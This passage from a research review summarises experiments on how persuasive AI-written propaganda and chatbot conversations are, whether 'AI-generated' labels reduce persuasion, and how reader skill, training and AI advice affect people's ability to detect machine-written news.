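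Experiments with two later models give no sign that single messages from a larger model are more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British participants read 200-word messages by GPT-4o in one experiment and by GPT-4.5 in another. The published comparisons imply effects of about 7.2 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, although training GPT-4.5 took an estimated five times as much computing. The participants and some of the issues differed between the experiments, so this is not a controlled test.

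### GPT-3 against real propaganda

The texts in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* are much closer to fake news than policy arguments are. The researchers took six short articles from covert campaigns that Iran or Russia probably backed, and summed up each article's main claim in a thesis statement. Several of these claims are false or debatable, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Agreeing with such a statement is almost the same as judging it true.

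The researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each original, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, and had it write three articles per topic. They rejected drafts only if they were too long or too short. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans rated four of the thesis statements without reading anything and the other two after reading an article on each.

| What people had read | Agreed with the thesis |
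|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unselected articles raised agreement by 19 points, compared with 23 for the originals. Two of its 18 articles did not make the intended claim, and excluding them closed more than half of the gap. As in the scaling study, failing to do the task reduced persuasiveness more than any subtler weakness the researchers identified.

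Editing the prompt helped about as much. The researchers replaced the excerpt from the original article with the clearly worded thesis and corrected the English of the sample articles. Combining this with selection produced the only GPT-3 articles that did better than the originals, but the 52.7% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the "best" article on each topic by how many readers agreed after reading it. If each article had about 400 readers, chance alone would raise the best of three by about two percentage points. A propagandist relying on their own judgment might also pick a less persuasive article.

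The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors. Only 52% of readers thought they were well written and 39% found them trustworthy, yet reading them nearly doubled agreement with their claims. GPT-3's articles rated at least as high on both measures but persuaded slightly fewer people. Articles evidently didn't need clean prose to persuade readers, and a higher credibility rating didn't guarantee that they would persuade more of them.

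No comparable figure exists for GPT-2. Kreps and colleagues found that GPT-2's news stories did little to change readers' policy views, but policy views are harder to change than agreement with the specific claim in an article someone has just read. Comparing this result with the one for GPT-3 therefore can't show how much the later model improved.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a case outside the laboratory, DC Weekly, a supposedly American news site that belonged to a Russian influence campaign. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, changing little more than the source's name. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. A few articles went online with notes about the slant requested in the prompt, which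 gave away the use of AI regardless of how well the articles were written.

The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the website switched to AI assistance and ten published after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods.

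The comparison is realistic but poorly controlled, because people at other outlets had written the earlier articles and the site changed its sources at the same time as its method. Ten articles per period are also too few to show that the earlier and later articles are equally persuasive. Output clearly rose, to 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the site's busiest earlier period. GPT-3 may have helped the site's operators mainly by making articles cheaper rather than more convincing.

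### Newer models and conversation

Newer models have changed opinions most in conversations, where they can respond to what a person says. In the British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than messages it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in 2025. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer result may reflect better models, but the experiment compared a chat in which the AI typed about 600 words with a video of at most a minute.

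More capable models weren't always more persuasive. Across the second experiment's two issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 19 points, ahead of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, at 12. Yet Grok 4 had roughly doubled an earlier OpenAI model's score on an expert-level exam. Later training can also matter more than size. In the British experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, while ten times as much computing in the original training added about 1.6 points.

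*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models probably succeed in conversation partly because they write long replies quickly. In experiments that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

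Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly didn't notice which were which. When the British team told a version of Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

If the advantage comes from the amount of information, it may largely disappear in a news item of fixed length. This is a guess, because none of these experiments had a 2026 model write a news item.

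### Labels don't clearly help

A label could protect people who can't recognise machine text if they discounted whatever they knew a machine had written. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Everyone read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

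The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it could still have removed up to about a fifth of the effect. The effect was 1.0 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label. This difference was not significant, although older people did respond less to messages labelled as AI than to those labelled as human. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the result doesn't come from people ignoring the labels.

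Labels were unlikely to have much effect in this setting, because the researchers described the model as an expert, corrected its factual errors by hand and chose policies on which few people have firm views. Readers of an argument can also weigh its reasons, whoever wrote it. A report that a minister has taken a bribe gives them much less to weigh, so the source might matter more. But in the earlier labelling experiment, labels only slightly reduced the perceived accuracy of news headlines.

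### From minutes to months

The same difference between arguments and reports limits how far the scaling study applies to fake news. Its messages were meant to persuade readers to accept a policy, not to convince them that an invented event had happened. Coherence may be enough to make a policy argument persuasive, but an invented report also needs plausible names, places and details, which could improve with model size even after coherence stops improving.

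Nearly all the single-message results come from questions people answered immediately after reading, so some readers may have repeated what the text had just told them. The few delayed measurements concern conversations. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the experiments with debaters, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. How quickly the effect of one fake article fades is unknown.

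*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult even with widespread AI use, partly because most people read little political news. But a propagandist can use a model to write many differently worded versions of the same claim, and none of the experiments on single messages tested the effect of reading that claim week after week.

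## How reader skill, training and effort change detection

The same articles can fool some readers far more often than others. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, showed 30 articles by GPT-4o to nine freelancers. The four who didn't use LLMs for writing mistook 43% of the articles for human work, while the five who often did mistook 7%. The rate at which articles fool readers therefore depends on the readers as well as the text, so if two studies used different readers, a difference between their rates may have little to do with the generators.

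### Three short lessons for crowd workers

After finding that untrained readers couldn't tell GPT-3's text from human text, Clark and colleagues recruited another 1,170 Mechanical Turk workers and gave each of them one of three short lessons before the same task:

- **Instructions** told workers to watch for repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style can mislead.
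- **Examples** had them guess who wrote three practice texts, with the right answer and a short explanation after each guess.
- **Comparison** showed each practice text beside one from the opposite source with the same opening, and workers picked the machine's.

The false-alarm rates and d′ in the table are estimates from the published hit rates and shares of "human" answers.

| Lesson | Accuracy, all texts | Accuracy, news | Hit rate, news | False-alarm rate, news | d′, news |
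|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 51% | 37% | about 32% | 0.1 |
| Instructions | 52% | 56% | 43% | about 31% | 0.3 |
| Examples | 55% | 53% | 45% | about 39% | 0.2 |
| Comparison | 53% | 52% | 48% | about 44% | 0.1 |

Overall accuracy was highest after readers saw the examples, at 55%. The gain was statistically significant for all the texts combined, but not for stories, news or recipes separately. Stories contributed most to the gain, perhaps because the examples corrected a belief that machines can't be creative.

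On news, the lessons with practice texts mainly made people more suspicious. After the comparison lesson, workers caught 48% of GPT-3's articles instead of 37%, but they also rejected about 44% of the journalists' articles instead of 32%. Their fooled rate fell by 11 points, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the first experiment, even though the texts were the same and the workers were no better at telling GPT-3's articles from the journalists'.

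The written instructions did best on news. They seem to have raised the hit rate without raising false alarms, which makes sense if they stopped people from relying on grammar. But the five-point gain in accuracy is about as large as its margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

The examples also made workers more confident. They answered "definitely" for 66% of the news items, compared with 52% without a lesson, while their accuracy rose by two points.

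### Practice, a guide and a reward

Three practice texts are very little training, and workers who earn a fixed $1.25 to $2.25 for the whole task have little reason to spend long on it. The RoFT game gave its student players far more practice. Dugan and colleagues gave two sections of the course different instructions and incentives. Group A got basic instructions and were asked to play for half an hour, for two points of extra course credit whatever their score. Group B got a detailed guide with typical model errors, annotated examples and tips, and earned one point of extra credit for every 250 points in the game, up to two points of credit. At the average of 2.08 points a round, a player would need about 240 rounds to earn full credit.

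Group B's scores rose with the number of rounds played (correlation 0.42), while Group A's didn't (−0.06). Both groups saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone doesn't seem to have been enough to improve scores.

Because Group B received the guide and the reward together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Group B also had a reason to play longer. If its weaker players gave up early, average scores in later rounds would rise even if nobody had learned anything. In the exit survey, having read the guide predicted a player's score better than any other answer, but keen students are probably more likely to read a guide.

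Effort seems to matter too. Players scored higher in rounds they spent more time on, although they generally became faster with practice. Skill also varied widely. Some players with at least 20 rounds averaged more than 3.8 points, nearly twice the overall mean. Most of the machine text in the game came from GPT-2, which made plenty of errors that a patient player could learn to notice.

### People who write with LLMs

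Text by later models contains fewer such errors, yet some people recognise it almost every time. Russell and colleagues used 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. An LLM wrote a counterpart to each of these, given its title, subtitle, length and publication. Readers earned $2 per article. They judged whether a human or an LLM had written it, rated their confidence, highlighted the clues they had used and explained their decision in a paragraph.

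All nine freelancers read the first batch, and the five frequent users, whom the researchers call experts, also read the other four batches. To make the machine text harder to catch, the researchers had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased in one batch and, in another, prompted o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024, to sound more human. The table shows the share of machine-written articles each expert caught.

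| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, "humanized" | False alarms, all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

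The experts' majority vote was wrong about one article out of 300, which o1-pro had written. Individually, the experts were about 91% accurate on average, misjudging 28 articles each. Voting removes most of these mistakes as long as the readers make them on different articles. If five people are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 99% of the time. Voting does little for people who are nearly guessing. If each were right 52% of the time, a majority of five would be right about 54% of the time.

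Skill can fail quickly, as it did for Expert 3, who caught nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only five of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of its humanized ones. The o1-pro articles were informal in ways that Expert 3 took as proof of a human author. Expert 2 relied heavily on words that LLMs overuse, but had never used Claude and didn't know which words it overuses, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as AI-generated. Three other experts who hadn't used Claude caught nearly all of its articles, so most of the skill carried over to an unfamiliar model.

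The experts' most common clue was vocabulary, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic sentences, a lack of originality, and optimistic but vague conclusions. In o1-pro's articles, they paid more attention to signs of a human author. For instance, journalists repeat "says", while an LLM varies it with "notes" or "explains".

The four non-users looked at some of the same features but misread them. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, and they flagged journalism as AI-written because its tone was neutral. They also thought that people write more grammatically than machines. The experts knew that people make more mistakes, and a reader who knows this can treat the absence of grammar errors as a clue that a machine wrote the text.

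### Why crowd workers can still be guessing

The non-users flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles and about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of roughly 0.1. The experts flagged 93% and 3% of the same articles, for a d′ of about 3.3. Clark and colleagues' untrained workers did about as well on GPT-3's news as the non-users did on GPT-4o's. A chance-level result shows that a particular group of readers couldn't tell two sets of texts apart, but there may still be differences that are easy to see for someone who knows them.

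More text and more care evidently don't help readers much if they look for the wrong things. Clark and colleagues' crowd workers had a harder task in some ways, judging extracts of little more than 100 words for a basic 25 cents each. Russell and colleagues' non-users read full articles for $2 each and had to justify every verdict, yet they still did barely better than chance. They also didn't realise how badly they were doing, rating their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, against 4.4 for the experts.

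Ordinary readers appear to perform more like the non-users. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people, whose average accuracy was no higher than 60% for any medium. Familiarity with deepfakes affected their answers in every medium.

It is less clear that using LLMs made Russell and colleagues' experts so good at detecting AI-generated text. The researchers noticed one reader with a nearly perfect score, then looked for four more with similar backgrounds. These experts use LLMs for editing, copywriting and fiction, so they are presumably also practised writers who read closely. The study had only nine readers, too few to separate the two explanations. The researchers also didn't ask the experts whether the articles were true, so the experts' success doesn't show that they would reject a false claim.

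### Local knowledge

In the experiment with South African news reports altered by GPT-4o, knowing the subject didn't clearly help readers judge whether an article was true or whether a machine wrote it, after accounting for South African readers' greater trust in all the articles. Such knowledge ought to help more with judging truth than authorship. Half of the South Africans read news about their country at least weekly, compared with 15% of the other participants. Schlippe and colleagues found that frequent readers tended to make fewer mistakes about the true articles but more about the false ones.

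Participants also ticked the features that had influenced each judgment. South Africans cited their own knowledge of the topic equally often when they were right and when they were wrong (15.5%). People from other countries relied more on writing quality, which they cited slightly more often when they were wrong. Logical coherence was the most promising cue. Readers from other countries cited it for 20% of correct judgments and 12% of incorrect ones, though South Africans showed no such difference. This fits the RoFT players' success with contradictions, but the evidence is weak because only 33 readers were from other countries.

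Local knowledge may help readers spot fake news only when the generator has to invent details that residents can check. The story about local elections may have given Williams and colleagues' London readers such details, while South African readers could not check the unnamed insiders GPT-4o cited.

### How long a reader stays alert

A reader's performance can also change within one sitting. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, and the reported numbers of people and judgments are inconsistent with each other.

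The early improvement is also hard to interpret because nearly every item was machine-written, so a reader who got into the habit of answering "machine" would seem to be learning. The later decline is based on a minority of readers, since half of the participants judged 12 fragments or fewer and three-quarters stopped by the 22nd. Fatigue after 30 news items is plausible, but these data don't establish when it starts.

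Loth and colleagues also found that people who said they were more familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately. The correlation was 0.35, so familiarity accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

### Asking ChatGPT or another person

Readers outside an experiment can ask for a second opinion. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, studied how much weight people give such advice. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 short Japanese news articles. People wrote ten of them, a Japanese GPT-2 wrote ten, and GPT-2 continued a human-written opening in the other ten.

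The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from a fellow student and could revise their own. Accuracy is 100% minus the error in percentage points, so a student who answers 70% when the correct answer is 100% scores 70%. A student who always answered 50% would have scored about 60%.

The researchers measured reliance as the fraction of the distance that a student moved towards the advice:

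weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

On a scale from 0 (the student ignored the advice) to 1 (the student adopted it completely), the average was 0.59 for GPT-4's advice and 0.33 for fellow students' advice. Yet GPT-4's estimates were hardly better, with an average accuracy of 72.1% against 71.9%. Students started at about 71% and ended at 73.4% with GPT-4's advice and 72.7% with peer advice. Their accuracy improved over the 30 rounds, with no sign of the fatigue that Loth and colleagues describe.

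In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 133 new students and added advice from university linguists. The students gave the linguists' advice the most weight (0.55), ahead of advice from ChatGPT (0.51) and fellow students (0.32) (Fu and Hanaki, 2026). But the linguists' estimates averaged only 69% accuracy. Unlike the students, the linguists had no financial reason to try hard, so this isn't a fair test of their ability. The weights still show that people may follow a source for its reputation when they can't check its answers.

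In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) let 158 students bid for help in judging articles written by either GPT-2 or GPT-4o. The students' first bids averaged about 205 yen a round for a GPT-4o chatbot, perhaps because of ChatGPT's reputation, and 99 yen for a chat with another student. Neither kind of help made them more accurate than rereading the article on their own.

In a separate check, the chatbot did better than the students' first estimates on GPT-2's news but worse on GPT-4o's. Students who were given GPT-4o's news overestimated how well the chatbot would do. Asking an LLM for help may therefore work best on text from older models, which readers are least likely to need help with.

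### When readers and generators change together

People who rated Grover's and GPT-2's articles in 2019 had seen hardly any machine-written text. Readers in 2026 see it regularly, knowingly or not, even in ordinary newspapers. A study from 2019 and one from 2026 therefore differ in their readers as well as their generators.

Readers' growing experience can hide how much harder a new model is to detect. Suppose readers in 2021 had a d′ of 0.4 against GPT-2, and different readers in 2026 have a d′ of 0.3 against a new LLM, a difference of only 0.1. If the 2026 readers would score 0.8 on the old GPT-2 articles, the new model has cut their sensitivity by 0.5. Experience can also shift bias, as Clark and colleagues' lessons did, and lower the fooled rate without making readers better at detection.

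Comparing studies without accounting for reader skill can also make a newer model seem far less convincing than an older one. Russell and colleagues' experts missed 7% of GPT-4o's articles, while Clark and colleagues' crowd workers missed 53% of GPT-2's news.

Researchers can test whether readers have improved by showing old articles to new readers. Fu and Hanaki's advice experiment came close to this by using the same 30 articles in late 2023, in late 2024 and between June and October 2025. By the 2025 sessions, students used ChatGPT on substantially more days a week, but they were no better at recognising GPT-2's text. Their accuracy before seeing any advice was about 69.5%, compared with 70.8% in the earlier sessions, and no two groups differed significantly.

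That result covers only two years, both after ChatGPT's release, and students at one university. It also concerns GPT-2, whose text ChatGPT users rarely see. Knowing that LLMs overuse "crucial" is little help in recognising GPT-2's text, whose faults are repetition and incoherence. Readers could therefore have become much better at recognising LLM text without getting any better at recognising GPT-2's.

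A better way to compare generators is to test both on similar readers at the same time, as Fu and Hanaki did in the bidding experiment in January 2025. They had a Japanese GPT-2 and GPT-4o each extend human-written news items of different lengths to about 400 characters. The two sets of 22 articles had the same human-written openings, except for two articles in each set that the model wrote from scratch. Each student judged only one set, first after 30 seconds of reading and again after up to two more minutes.

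| Students' accuracy | GPT-2 news | GPT-4o news |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 72% | 68% |
| Final estimate | 76% | 69% |

The students scored about four points lower on GPT-4o's text than on GPT-2's at first, and seven points lower after a second reading. (The paper's text gives the first gap as 5.2 points, but its group averages imply 4.2.) Answering 50 every time would have scored 72.5% on these articles. The students' first estimates for GPT-2's news were no better than that, and even their final estimates for GPT-4o's news were worse.

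The extra reading time helped only with GPT-2, probably because its text contained errors that students could catch on a second reading. Afterwards, 89% of the students said they had looked for unnatural grammar or wording and 83% for breaks in logic, checks that work better on GPT-2's text than on GPT-4o's. Only 27% said they had looked for factual errors.

The experiment supports the view that LLM text is harder to detect than text from earlier generators for readers of the same period. The size of the gap is less certain, because the GPT-2 model was a medium-sized Japanese one and readers' percentage estimates can't be converted into a rate of how often they were fooled. The result also describes only these students, 63% of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly but only 8% of whom had ever paid for it. People like Russell and colleagues' experts, who know the words and endings LLMs tend to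 use, might find GPT-4o's half of an article easier to spot than GPT-2's.
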